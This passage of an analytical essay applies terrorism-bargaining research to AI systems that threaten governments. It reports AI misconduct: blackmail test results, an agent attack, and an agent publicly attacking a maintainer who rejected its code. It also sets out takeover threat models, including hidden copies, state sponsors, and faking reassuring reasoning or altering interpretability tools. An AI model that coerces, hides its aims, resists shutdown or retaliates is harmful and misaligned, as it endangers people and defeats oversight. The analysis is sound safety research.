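Meeting human terrorists' demands can also shift power. Freed prisoners may return to fighting, and a ransom can pay for the next attack, but neither usually changes the balance between a small group and a state by much. Territory can change it more, yet the groups Abrahms studied achieved only territorial aims. So a demand that strengthens the coercer can sometimes succeed.

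It also matters whether the target can take the concession back. A government that lends computers on its own territory to an AI system can later cut off their electricity, at least until the system copies itself elsewhere. A government that promises not to shut the system down can break its promise. But if the system becomes more capable in the meantime, the government cannot undo the improvement.

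### When an AI system no longer needs people

An AI system that depends on people has a selfish reason to spare them. Mohseni examines what happens as this dependence ends. He models humans and AI dividing a fixed stock of resources, and asks whether humans end up at least as well off as they were before AI existed. A peaceful agreement does not guarantee this, because each side accepts any deal that is better for it than a breakdown in talks, and a breakdown could leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

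If the AI does not care about people, they can stay above their old standard of living only if they have enough leverage. Their leverage is the share of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation plus the share that humans could destroy if talks failed, and it must exceed the share of resources that humans need.

Suppose AI technology makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's formula, people then need 20% of the resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 15% of its output without their cooperation, and they could destroy another 10%, their leverage is 25%, which can be enough. If robots replaced most human workers, so that the AI would lose only 5% without human cooperation, leverage would fall to 15%, and the AI would accept no agreement that maintained the old standard of living.

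After that, people would depend on how much the AI cared about them. Mohseni shows that if the AI's appetite for resources keeps growing with its capability, the concern people would need from it approaches complete agreement with human interests. Less concern is enough if its appetite has a limit.

The result depends on assumptions that Mohseni states but does not prove. He assumes that as AI systems become more capable, their bargaining power grows, they need people less, humans would lose more in a conflict, and the damage humans could do shrinks relative to the AI's output. Most of his results also treat all AI systems as one party. He considers Matthew Barnett's objection that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that such a system might leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs.

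His model describes a division of resources, not a threat of mass casualties, but it suggests q depends on how far ahead the target looks. Suppose the chance of harm after compliance is 2% a year while the AI system depends on people and 20% a year afterwards. If that dependence lasts five years, q is about 0.1 over those five years, the same as for the human group, and about 0.7 over ten years.

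An AI system that negotiates and keeps its word for several years may only be waiting to attack. arcaderhetoric notes that making a deal now is compatible with attacking later. Mohseni recommends binding AI systems to future terms while humans can still halt their development. But if those terms relied on promises enforced by code, a coercer in hiding would struggle to let anyone verify those promises.

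### Why a target might accept a doubtful promise

Shulman argues that a government facing certain death might accept a promise it could not verify. The compliance rule supports this when the threat is beyond doubt. With k and p both at 1, and L and S as in the human case, a target that thought limited and unlimited aims equally likely would meet a demand of up to 475. Even if it were sure that the aims were unlimited (q = 0.9), it would meet one of up to 50. Uncertainty about goals hurts a coercer most when its threat is already in doubt.

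Shulman adds that the system could argue that it would give up little by sparing people, a claim he considers "not totally unbelievable". It could also offer technology whose benefits the target could check at once. The target would then lose less by complying, but the offer would not show what the system would do later.

He also gives a historical counterexample. Most of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local peoples who had joined the Spanish because they resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. Joining the Spanish may have looked reasonable at the time, but the allies were poorly placed to judge what the Spanish would want after winning.

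#### Thompson's self-interested superintelligence

Thompson gives a reason why q might be low even if the AI system cares only about itself. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. If governments can punish theft at an acceptable cost, the system buys the zinc. If the system is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only part of what people have, because they can move to a rival's territory.

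If people cannot escape, a patient system still does better by taxing them than by taking everything, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards. Let S be what it gains by taking everything in the first year, s what it can take in each later year, and T what it could collect each year in tax. With a discount factor of d, it prefers to tax if

**d(S − s) ≥ S − T**

Suppose that taking everything yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxation yields 35 every year. The system chooses taxation if its discount factor is at least 65/90, or about 0.72. An AI system that is safe while it waits, with a factor of 0.99, would tax people, while a hunted system with a factor of 0.69 would take everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because backups would let it live indefinitely, but backups do not protect it from discovery.

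In his bleakest case, the system has only one chance to take anything. Since it cannot steal what does not yet exist, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays in advance for more. A target could similarly deliver a concession gradually, so that the coercer would lose the remaining deliveries if it attacked. This protection would weaken as the last delivery approached.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the system and the system is also impatient. His conclusion depends on people producing something the system wants. He argues that even a system better than humans at everything might leave routine work to them and use its own time for harder problems. Mohseni answers that it would do so only if people's work were worth more to it than the resources they need. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell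 by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

If a system wants nothing from people, Thompson suggests paying it to avoid harmful side effects, provided that the agreement can be enforced without using too many resources. Enforcement would be hard if the system were stronger than any government.

His model also implies that a system that values what people produce has less reason to kill them after they comply, which lowers q, but also less reason to kill them after they refuse, which lowers p. If both fell by 0.1, the largest demand would not change. To make its threat believable, such a system would still need some other reason to carry it out, such as protecting its reputation.

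### Reading an AI system's aims

A government cannot directly examine a terrorist leader's thoughts, but it can examine an AI model if it has the model's weights. Interpretability researchers try to use a model's internal activity to work out what information it is using and what it is trying to do. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which investigators can read.

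Even a fairly unreliable test of the system's aims could be valuable. Suppose the target starts at even odds and the test reports that the aims are limited. If the test is right 60% of the time for both types, q falls from 0.475 to 0.39 and the largest demand rises from 13 to 55. If it is right 80% of the time, q falls to 0.22 and the largest demand rises to 140. These accuracy figures are invented, and measuring real ones would require models whose aims the testers already knew. Such models might be easier to assess than a system trying to hide its aims.

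Current methods for identifying an AI system's goals do not appear reliable enough for a government to stake many lives on them. Thompson, citing a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, writes that developers still cannot reliably tell which subgoals even a simple AI system will adopt, or why. A system's written reasoning is easier to read but can be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was consistent with either a wish to survive or distrust of the executive. METR's investigators inferred likely motives from the agents' records of the Hugging Face attack, but explaining one attack is easier than predicting what a system would do with more power.

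Working out an AI's goals would be harder if it were a coercer. It would have an incentive to write its reasoning with the government in mind, and a system with unlimited aims could produce the same reassuring text as one with limited aims. The developer's copy of the model might no longer match the one making the threat. Shulman also points out that a system could alter the results of tools used to examine it if it had taken control of the computers they run on.

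Even if a government correctly identified an AI system's aims before a settlement, those aims could change afterwards. Abrahms acknowledges that human groups may adopt larger aims after achieving smaller ones. An AI system that won the right to improve itself could change more thoroughly than any human group.

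## Legitimacy and the terms of a settlement

A government that settles with a human group can offer the group's members a place in public life, which they would lose if they returned to violence. The offer makes sense only if the group has some legitimacy, meaning that enough people consider its cause or conduct proper by their society's norms. A group can have legitimacy among its supporters but none with the government it is fighting.

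Legitimacy affects two terms in the compliance rule. S, the extra loss from yielding to this particular coercer, is lower if many voters think the coercer's demands have some merit. q, the chance of harm after compliance, is lower if the coercer expects to do better in politics than by attacking again.

### How terrorist groups end

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, tried to measure how often terrorist groups turn to politics. Their full study, published by the US research organisation RAND, covers 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. They excluded groups that were still active and groups whose members had moved to other terrorist organisations, then judged which cause had contributed most to the end of each of the remaining 268. RAND (2008), Jones's testimony to the US Congress, gives separate figures for religious groups.

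| Main reason the group ended | All groups | Religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| Members turned to nonviolent politics | 43% | 11% |
| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% | 73% |
| The group achieved its aims | 10% | 0% |
| Military force defeated the group | 7% | 16% |

The 43% is about 115 groups, or 18% of the full sample. Negotiated settlements account for only part of it, because it also includes groups that gave up violence without any agreement, such as a French left-wing group that briefly turned to terrorism to protest the 2001 war in Afghanistan. The victories include groups that did little to bring about the change they wanted, such as several Armenian groups that disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent.

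Groups with narrow goals, such as a change of policy or control of territory, were more likely to end through politics than groups that wanted an empire or a social revolution. Jones and Libicki suggest that governments have less to lose by meeting narrow demands. An AI system whose goals nobody could identify would be hard to place on this scale from narrow to broad goals.

Outside support also affects whether a group settles. Terrorist groups need money, safe houses and recruits, and some get help from foreign states. The FMLN, a rebel movement in El Salvador, began to lose its foreign aid when the Soviet Union collapsed. It signed a peace agreement in January 1992 and became a legal political party. Mozambique's RENAMO made peace the same year and won 112 seats in the 1994 elections.

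### Northern Ireland

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic of Ireland. It found recruits and hiding places in nationalist districts, raised money from sympathisers in the United States, and received shiploads of weapons from Libya in the 1980s. Its political wing, Sinn Féin, contested elections. In 1981 Bobby Sands, an IRA prisoner on hunger strike, won a seat in the British Parliament, which showed that the prisoners had thousands of supporters.

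Sinn Féin gave the British government someone to negotiate with. It joined formal talks in 1997, after the IRA declared a ceasefire, and those talks led to the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998. According to the RAND study, the agreement covered constitutional change, the government of Northern Ireland, security, disarmament and paramilitary prisoners. The IRA was not a party to it. The British and Irish governments signed a supporting treaty, and voters in both parts of Ireland approved the settlement in referendums.

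A splinter group killed 29 people in Omagh four months after the agreement, and the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. But republicans could now pursue a united Ireland by winning votes, and in 2007 Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, became Northern Ireland's deputy first minister. The support that had sustained the IRA's campaign also made his political career possible.

### Do talks make terrorists legitimate?

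Many scholars object to political talks with terrorists. Toros (2008), in *‘We Don’t Negotiate with Terrorists!’*, quotes Paul Wilkinson, who called talks with the men who killed 58 tourists at Luxor, Egypt, in 1997 "totally unacceptable" because they would treat criminals as legitimate negotiating partners. Walter Laqueur argued that compromise gives terrorists full recognition and leads to more attacks. Peter Neumann, summarizing the case against talks, adds that talks undermine people who have sought change peacefully.

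Toros replies that a government can recognise a group only on its own behalf, not on behalf of society. In a University of Kent talk, she says that groups such as the IRA and Sinn Féin get their legitimacy from their supporters. Governments usually require a ceasefire before talks and a permanent end to violence in the final agreement. The group therefore has to change its behaviour to gain wider acceptance, which may strengthen the norm against political violence.

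Talks might also reduce violence by giving the group a lawful outlet for its grievances, strengthening members who favour politics, or gradually changing the whole group. Refusing to talk can have the opposite effect. Toros cites research on Sri Lanka, where constant talk of terrorism made Sinhalese parties afraid of losing elections unless they backed the toughest measures against the Tamil Tigers. In terms of the compliance rule, the terrorist label had raised S.

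Duhart (2018) complicates both positions. Insurgents often reject the legal legitimacy a government can offer and want other forms of recognition. They also compete with each other for legitimacy, so an offer that satisfies one faction may offend another.

Toros's argument that talks can strengthen a moderate faction would not apply to an AI coercer whose copies all decided alike, because it would have no such faction. The argument about lawful outlets fits better, since an AI system has no vote and no right to sue. But such an outlet would help only if the system wanted something that courts or politics could provide.

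### What an AI system would lack

An AI system could replace some of the support that human groups need by stealing money, hiding on rented computers, and running more copies of itself instead of finding recruits. It would have more difficulty replacing the supporters, recognised grievances and legal standing that help make a settlement possible.

- **A constituency:** Sinn Féin could show how many people had voted for it. An AI system could create millions of copies, but few people would accept this as evidence of popular support. With no community behind it, the system would also have no supporters to lose if it killed civilians, which removes one restraint that human groups face.
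- **Recognised grievances:** Many people who condemned the IRA accepted that Catholics in Northern Ireland had suffered discrimination. In the interview with Patel, Shulman suggests that AI systems could argue that they never elected the officials they have to obey. Some people might find this persuasive, especially if they thought AI systems could suffer, but there is no agreement that such systems have any interests a government could wrong.
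- **Standing to sign:** An armed group may have no legal standing, but its members are still people in law. A government can pardon them, release them from prison or let them run for office. In the 1980s, Italy offered shorter sentences to terrorists who left their groups and provided information, and 389 had accepted by 1989. It could make these offers without recognising the groups themselves.
- **Courts that would enforce a deal:** An AI system cannot sue a government that breaks its promise. Peace agreements with human groups also depend more on politics and outside guarantors than on courts, but former fighters can at least go to court over an unlawful arrest or the loss of their property.

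Some American states have explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and inanimate objects. Elsewhere, an AI system generally lacks legal personhood because no law grants it. A legal person does not have to be human, since a company is one and can own property, make contracts and sue.

Because an AI coercer would lack standing, voters might object more strongly to a deal with it, which would raise S. For the same reason, the system would have grounds to doubt the government's promises. If it expected the government to delete it as soon as it disarmed, it would want to keep the weapon after a settlement, and the risk of a later attack would remain.

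### Contract and property rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. It argues that under present law, AI companies would own these systems and could switch them off or retrain them at will. A system whose goals differed from its owner's would therefore expect to lose any chance of achieving its own goals.

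They illustrate the danger with a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI system down, retraining it or taking full control of it, and the AI system attacks by permanently disempowering humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1000 each | AI system 5000, humans 0 |
| AI system holds back | AI system 0, humans 5000 | 3000 each |

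This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each side does better by attacking. Threatening to punish the AI system does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem either. The AI system would expect humans to break that promise eventually, because they could use the computers for a more obedient system. Salib and Goldstein also show that small changes in the payoffs can make such a right useless. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would rather leave the AI system alone than give it enough to make it obey.

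Contracts are different because both sides gain from trade. For example, humans might provide computing power in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth slightly more to each side than the 5,000 that either could gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein point to a trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is encouraging evidence about people, but it does not show how an AI system would respond to trade.

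#### Would trade be worth more than an attack?

This calculation values a trade in the distant future the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but it also limits what an endless series of trades can be worth. If a party's discount factor is 0.99 per trade, all its future trades together are worth only 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. Trade must therefore be frequent. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, 17 trades a year would be enough. A hunted system with a yearly factor of 0.69 would need about 520 trades a year, and it might struggle to find enough willing partners.

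Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side may attack because it expects the other to. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and a side that keeps trading gets nothing if the other attacks. Trading is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 14,000, a chance above 10% is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights before they are dangerous would be a believable sign that humans intend to cooperate, because humans would be giving something up.

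They also consider several objections:

- **People may have nothing to sell.** Like Thompson, Salib and Goldstein think that a superior AI system might still hire people, but only if what it lacks is something people do not need, such as advanced computer chips. If it is short of energy, it may prefer to let them starve.
- **Wealth could make the system more dangerous.** It might buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer had reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would forbid this, require the system to disclose what it does with its computing power, and punish violations by taking away property or the right to trade. They also argue against giving AI systems rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.
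- **The rights might be hard to withdraw.** Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably agree to revoke them after a serious attack. But if AI systems expect this, the promise of lasting rights becomes less believable.

#### What rights would mean for a coercer

Salib and Goldstein are trying to prevent a general conflict, not to settle a threat already under way. They acknowledge that a contract in which humans and AI systems simply promise not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because no court would survive a breach. But courts would survive an attack on one city, and they could seize whatever the AI system owned. The prospect of losing its property could therefore help lower q for a smaller threat, if the system valued the property enough.

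The system could not use contract law to collect what it had demanded, because courts generally refuse to enforce promises made under threat. A government could pass a special law to honour its side of a settlement, but a later parliament might repeal it. Legal rights would help mainly by giving an AI system a lawful way to get what it wanted before making any threat. Granting those rights for the first time in response to a threat would reward that threat and encourage other systems to make their own.

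Contract rights would also give an AI system less than Sinn Féin gained in Northern Ireland. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, and note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts but cannot vote. Contract rights might be enough for a system seeking computing power, but a system seeking to change how humans govern themselves would still have no lawful way to do so.

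### One payment or a lasting settlement

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs have no legitimacy, but victims sometimes pay them. Toros notes that several writers who oppose political talks with terrorists accept that governments may sometimes have to negotiate over hostages. Once the hostages are free or the data is recovered, whoever made the deal does not have to share power with the kidnappers or gang, or trust them for years.

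A lasting settlement is harder because the promise has to hold for years. Suppose the chance of an attack after a settlement is 1% a year if the group has a place in politics and 5% a year if it doesn't. The other values are the same as in the human case, including an S of 50 for both groups.

| Period the target considers | Largest demand if the group has a place in politics | Largest demand if it does not |
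|---|---|---|
| One year | 245 | 225 |
| Ten years | 202 | 49 |

In this invented example, the place in politics is worth 20 to the group over one year and about 150 over ten. The gap grows because even a modest yearly risk accumulates. An AI coercer that wanted a single transfer of money might therefore lose little by lacking legitimacy, provided the target believed it would not return with another demand.

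A demand for non-interference, like the one in Shulman's scenario, may look easy to meet at first but depend more on legitimacy than a large ransom does. The government would hand over nothing, but it would have to leave the AI system alone indefinitely. Every new leader would have to decide whether to continue the arrangement, and opponents could campaign against it at each election.

### Borrowing legitimacy from people and states

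An AI system that lacked legitimacy might gain some from human supporters. Campaigners who believed that AI systems deserved rights could publicise its grievances and lobby for a settlement. They would have votes and legal rights, and attacking them would damage a democratic government politically. But their support would probably weaken if the system threatened mass casualties, just as terrorist attacks can turn a group's own community against it.

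The system could also work through a human front, such as a company or political party that signed agreements and owned property on its behalf. This would solve some of the system's legal problems, but the target would need to know that the front could keep its promises. Sinn Féin was useful in negotiations because the British government believed it could influence the IRA. A front that claimed to be independent of the AI system could not credibly promise to restrain it, and one that admitted the connection would lose much of the respectability that made it useful.

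A state sponsor could offer more, because it can sign treaties and protect computers on its own territory. In the interview, Shulman imagines AI systems approaching governments that are behind in AI or isolated internationally, and he names North Korea, China and Russia as possible partners. The systems would offer technology to help these countries catch up, in return for workers and infrastructure to build robots or server farms under the AI's control. They could also warn each government that another might accept the deal if it refused.

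Patel doubts that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI system build robot armies. Shulman answers in part that distrust between the great powers could make the offer attractive. A government that feared falling permanently behind its rivals might accept a risk it would otherwise reject. Shulman adds that the AI would need fewer allies if it made each of them much stronger, and that such allies could quickly become too dangerous to attack.

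A state sponsor would also give the target someone to threaten. A hidden AI system may have no cities or civilians, but its sponsor does, and the target could hold the sponsor responsible for an attack. The sponsor would then have a reason to restrain the system, and might be able to cut off its electricity. The sponsor's help could also end for reasons unrelated to the dispute, as the Soviet Union's support for the FMLN did. An AI system that wanted a state's protection would therefore have to give up some independence, at least until it had copied itself elsewhere or the state had come to depend on it.

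## Refusal to negotiate with a machine

Even if a state or a company signed an agreement on an AI system's behalf, the target might refuse to deal with the machine behind it. A government might refuse as a policy, because it expects future coercers to learn from its response and make more threats if it concedes. Officials and voters might also refuse as an emotional reaction to the current coercer, because they cannot bear to give in to a machine. Both kinds of refusal raise S in the compliance rule.

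### Why a pledge never to bargain breaks down

The United States and Israel have both said that they will not negotiate with terrorists who take hostages. The reasoning is that people who expect to gain nothing from hostages will stop taking them. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to make such a pledge. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe the order of moves:

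1. The government decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages will fail.
2. The group estimates its chances of taking hostages and of winning concessions, and attacks if it expects to gain.
3. If the attack succeeds, the government either concedes or refuses.

When the government makes its pledge, it does not know what refusing will cost, because that depends on whom the group captures.

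To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a concession is worth 100 to a coercer, the coercer loses 5 in wasted effort when a demand is refused, and half of all attempts fail before any bargaining starts. A human group might lose 20 in dead or captured members from a failed attempt, while an AI system with many copies might lose only 1.

| Chance that the government concedes, as the coercer sees it | Human group's expected gain | AI system's expected gain |
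|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | −3 |
| 10% | −7.25 | +2.25 |
| 30% | +3.25 | +12.75 |

The human group attacks only if it sees more than about a 24% chance of a concession, while the AI system needs only about 6%. The government's pledge therefore has to be much more believable to deter the AI system. Better security also deters the AI system less. If 90% of attempts failed, the human group would not attack even if it saw a 30% chance of a concession, but the AI system would still expect to gain 1.75.

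Some human groups attack even when they fully believe the pledge. Sandler and Arce note that fanatical groups may value publicity or martyrdom enough to gain from a mission that wins no concession. If publicity made a refused demand worth 30 to the human group in the example, the group would expect to gain 5 even with no hope of a concession. An AI system that wanted only computing power would probably care less about publicity, so a pledge it fully believed might work better on it than on a human group.

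A coercer has reason to doubt the pledge, however, because the government may regret it. Suppose that meeting a demand costs 100 directly, and that the pledge raises S from 50 to 150 because the government would lose its reputation by breaking it. If the other terms are the same as in the human case, the government would give in without the pledge if L were above 600, and with it if L were above 1000. If L were 10,000, conceding would cost 250 and reduce the expected loss by 2500, so the government would concede despite the pledge. Economists call such a pledge time-inconsistent, because the policy that looked best beforehand no longer looks best once the government faces the demand.

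Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that were willing to bargain with terrorists despite pledging not to. Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had captured at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. They suggest that a constitutional amendment, or a severe enough punishment for breaking the pledge, might hold a government to it, but governments find it hard to bind themselves this firmly.

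### Evidence from kidnapping

*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the US policy to a 1973 hostage crisis in Khartoum. The Palestinian group Black September had taken diplomats hostage and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who killed Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about this demand, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the group murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer became general policy, although nobody had first reviewed the alternatives.

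Brazil had done the opposite, releasing 15 prisoners for the kidnapped US ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. Each success seems to have encouraged a larger demand. But the government followed each release with mass arrests, and the guerrillas eventually lost.

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested the argument for refusal statistically. They compared groups of countries that differed in how often kidnappers won concessions. Their model lets the rate of kidnapping change at dates not fixed in advance. Jenkins reports how often cases involving citizens of each group of countries ended in concessions.

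| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, excluding the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for making concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler describes each concession as "trading one for one", because roughly one more kidnapping follows for every hostage the government gets back. The United States still had more victims than any other country after 2001, but he thinks it would have had many more if it had paid.

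Jenkins doubts that the US policy deters kidnappers. He counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year, which is too few to show a clear effect. Some kidnappers may not know about the policy or may not believe it. Many may not care, because they want publicity or are making demands of another government. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the kidnappings. Most were apparently criminal gangs after money, for whom a private ransom is as good as an official one.

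Two other studies found little sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* covers 1,185 Western hostages held between 2001 and 2016. The second study, by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, concluded that kidnappers often take whoever is within reach. A country's policy seems to matter more once its citizens are captive. According to Loertscher and Milton, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Jenkins cautions that the groups' hatred of the United States may explain part of the gap.

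France allows a comparison over time because in 2010 it resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America found that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in its data came after the failed raid that began this change. Some of the 12 died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, so refusing to pay was not the only cause.

These findings are easier to reconcile if payments encourage kidnapping in general. A group that received a ransom from one European government might use it to seize more foreigners, including Americans. Paying would then increase the danger to everyone without making the payer's own citizens likelier targets than other foreigners. A government that refused would bear all the harm from refusing but share the benefit with other countries.

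### Would refusal deter other AI systems?

An AI system trained on public text would probably know the US policy and how often the United States had broken it. If it used the 10.7% concession rate to estimate its chance of winning a concession, it would attack under the invented payoffs above, while a human group with the same estimate would not. That rate includes concessions by other governments, so it overstates how often the United States gave in.

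An AI system might also learn from how governments treated other systems. If a government publicly refused one system and survived, other systems might expect the same answer. Copies of the refused system would have especially good reason to expect it, since they would be making much the same threat. But this lesson is useful only if someone survives to apply it.

Suppose yielding does political damage of 20 and also raises the chance of another threat of the same size. That threat would bring the target an average loss of 0.3L, the same as refusing does in the human case. If yielding raises the chance by 10 percentage points, S is 20 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 1000 = 50, the figure used so far.

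| How much yielding raises the chance of another such threat | Largest demand met if L is 1000 | Largest demand met if L is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 230 | 2480 |
| 10 percentage points | 200 | 2180 |
| 50 percentage points | 80 | 980 |
| 100 percentage points | None | None |

In the last row, even a huge threat does not justify breaking the policy, because the next threat would be just as huge. Sandler's estimate of one new kidnapping for each concession would put a government in that row. But many groups can carry out kidnappings because they need little equipment. Few AI systems might ever have a weapon of mass destruction, so one concession might inspire few imitators. The risk of another threat would be much higher if the successful system kept its weapon and could threaten again.

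The first demand could also be the only one. If yielding gave an AI system enough power that it never needed to threaten again, there would be no later coercer to deter. The government might still have good reason to refuse because the concession itself would be so damaging, but that damage counts toward D rather than S. A government that expected refusal to destroy it also could not expect to benefit afterwards from a reputation for toughness.

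Leaders may also care less about the next threat than they do in the model, because a successor may have to face it. If they gave it half as much weight as in the model, a government in the last row of the table would start conceding, like one in the row above.

Refusal can also shift the threat to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Jenkins describes their ransom demands rising from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. An AI coercer that wanted computing power might threaten a company that owned data centres, or a smaller state with no policy of refusal.

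Jenkins finds that kidnapping declines most where the authorities catch kidnappers and destroy their organisations. A system with hidden copies would be hardest to stop in this way, so a government facing it would have to rely more on refusing to negotiate, which is the weaker method.

### How people bargain with machines

A policy of refusing to negotiate can survive only if the people carrying it out are willing to accept the consequences, and their willingness may depend on whether a human or a machine is making the demand. Experiments have compared how people treat human and artificial partners, but none involved a threat of mass casualties.

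The closest parallel is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to proposed splits of $10. Participants rejected offers of $1 or $2 more often when they thought a person had made them than when they thought a computer had. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with disgust and other negative emotions.

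This suggests a demand from a machine may provoke less anger, which would lower S. Refusing a program may be less satisfying than refusing a human blackmailer. But the participants had little reason to think the computer wanted anything or had chosen to treat them badly. An AI system that planned an attack and demanded a concession would look much more like a deliberate enemy.

Machines fare worse in other games. In 2019 Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a program, and misled some of them about which it was. Programs posing as people won more cooperation than real people did, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a program. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI partner to be about as cooperative as a human one, but took advantage of its cooperation more often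 than a human's.

The results differ partly because the games give people different chances to behave badly. A responder in the ultimatum game receives the unfair offer, so feeling less anger at a machine makes it easier to accept. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can exploit the other side, and feeling less guilt toward a machine makes that easier. An official in a standoff might therefore find it easier both to accept an AI system's terms and to break them. A system that predicted this would have reason to require the concession before giving up its weapon.

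Attitudes may also vary between countries. Karpus and colleagues reported in 2025 that American participants cooperated less with an artificial agent than with a person, while Japanese participants treated the two about equally. If voters differed in the same way, S would depend on which government the system threatened.

#### Experiments with language models

Also in 2025, Fabian Dvorak and colleagues published an online experiment in which 3,552 participants played several two-player games. People were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or a model. An AI coercer that left its identity in doubt might therefore avoid some of the hostility, but its claims might also be harder to check.

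In that experiment, a human player still received the money, so participants who treated ChatGPT badly were also hurting a person. Low sympathy for machines may extend to the people those machines represent. A person acting as a front for an AI coercer could face the same hostility if the connection became known.

People may also expect a language model to be unusually rational. In another 2025 experiment, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes used a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, so players who expect the others to reason carefully should choose low numbers. Participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people. Officials who expected an AI coercer to be this rational might doubt a threat it would gain nothing by carrying out, which would lower p.

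#### Small stakes and large threats

Someone who rejects $2 to punish an unfair proposer loses only that $2, while a leader who rejects a demand out of anger could lose a city. The laboratory results therefore give some idea of whether feelings make refusal more or less likely, but not of how large S would be compared with L.

Experiments between people suggest that anger matters less when acting on it costs more money. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported on ultimatum games in northeast India that varied the sum at stake by a factor of 1,000. Responders rejected unfair offers less often as the stakes rose, and rejected hardly any at the highest stakes. Most participants were poor, so the largest sums were worth many months' income.

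Even those responders were offered money, whereas a government under threat is asked to accept a loss. Its leaders consult advisers and decide under public scrutiny, perhaps in fear. Fear could make them yield sooner, but public anger could make yielding more damaging to them. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### The maintainer who refused an AI agent's code

A small dispute in February 2026 shows someone refusing an AI agent outside a laboratory. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun because the project required a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then published a post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI.

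Shambaugh did not accept the code. He replied in public, explained the project's policy, objected to the personal attack, and said that people and agents were still working out how to deal with one another. The agent later posted an apology. Shambaugh also wrote about the episode, warning that agents could use personal information to pressure people. It was unclear how far the agent's anonymous owner had directed its behaviour.

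The agent had not threatened him beforehand, so this was retaliation rather than coercion. Still, the terms of the compliance rule help explain why he held firm. Accepting one small change would have done little direct harm, but it would have undermined a rule meant for every agent that might send code. The post did real but limited harm to his reputation, and giving in after it appeared could not have undone that harm.

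Shambaugh refused the concession but was still willing to talk. Governments sometimes do the same. In Khartoum, the United States sent a senior official to talk to the hostage-takers even though it would not meet their demands. Talking to an AI coercer could help a government learn the system's goals or delay an attack, but it would also give a highly persuasive system a chance to change officials' minds.

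### Making deals before there is a threat

Some AI safety researchers argue that people should be more willing to bargain with machines. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer a misbehaving system money or computing power in return for honest work or evidence of its misconduct. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggests that a system with goals unlike its developer's might prefer such a deal to attempting a takeover. Peter Salib supports both deals and contract rights for AI systems because a system with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones.

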